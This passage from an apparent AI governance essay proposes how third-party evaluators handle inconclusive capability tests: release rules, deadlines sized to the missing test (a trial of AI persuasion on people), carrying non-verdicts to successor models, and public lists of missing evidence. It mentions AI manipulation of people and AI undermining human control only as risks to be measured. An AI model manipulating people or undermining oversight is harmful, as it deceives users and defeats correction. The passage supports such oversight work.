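| The developer limited access or time | no release | the hold continues |
| The evaluator had full access but didn't finish | restricted release | a different evaluator takes over, and the restrictions stay |
| No adequate test exists yet | the safeguards required for "present" | the safeguards stay, and the developer explains publicly what it has done to get a test built |

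The bottom row combines the precautionary default with a review. The developer has a strong reason to help build the test if the safeguards would be very expensive, but if they are cheap, the doubt may last for years without doing much harm.

The deadline should depend on how long the missing test would take. For harmful manipulation, the missing evidence is mostly about how people respond. Anthropic's test used simulated targets, so it couldn't show whether a real person would come to trust the model or keep a changed belief. Suppose a human persuader changes the minds of 20% of people on a harmless subject, and an evaluator wants to know whether the model changes the minds of 30%. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting that difference would need about 290 people in each group. If the evaluator also checked participants' beliefs a month later, three months would be a reasonable deadline,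 but ten business days would be too short.

The time limit should apply to the unresolved capability rather than to a single model, because otherwise every new model would reset the deadline. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 three weeks after the inconclusive result for Mythos 5.1, so a three-month limit on one model could expire long after the developer had replaced that model. The non-verdict and its original deadline would carry over to any successor that scores about as high on the same test, unless better evidence about the successor supports a verdict.

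The evaluator should also publish a list of the evidence still missing and who could supply each item. METR has done parts of this. It reported that it needed more hard tasks to test Claude Mythos 5, and its November assessment of Anthropic includes a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect, so a public list will sometimes have to be vague, and a regulator may need to see the full version.

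In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) gives a broader reason for publishing. She argues that it is premature to talk of "verifying" or "auditing" safety claims, because companies rarely make standardised claims and there are no settled methods for testing whether an AI system would try to undermine human control. Other researchers can't help develop those methods if they never see the evidence. On this view, a list of what is missing would be useful even when the evaluator doesn't know how to get it.

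The list also limits the evaluator's power to delay. Once the developer has supplied everything on it, the evaluator would have to issue a verdict or explain which new result raised a new doubt. The evaluator could still add items, since tests sometimes reveal problems nobody expected, but it would have to do so publicly and give a date for each.
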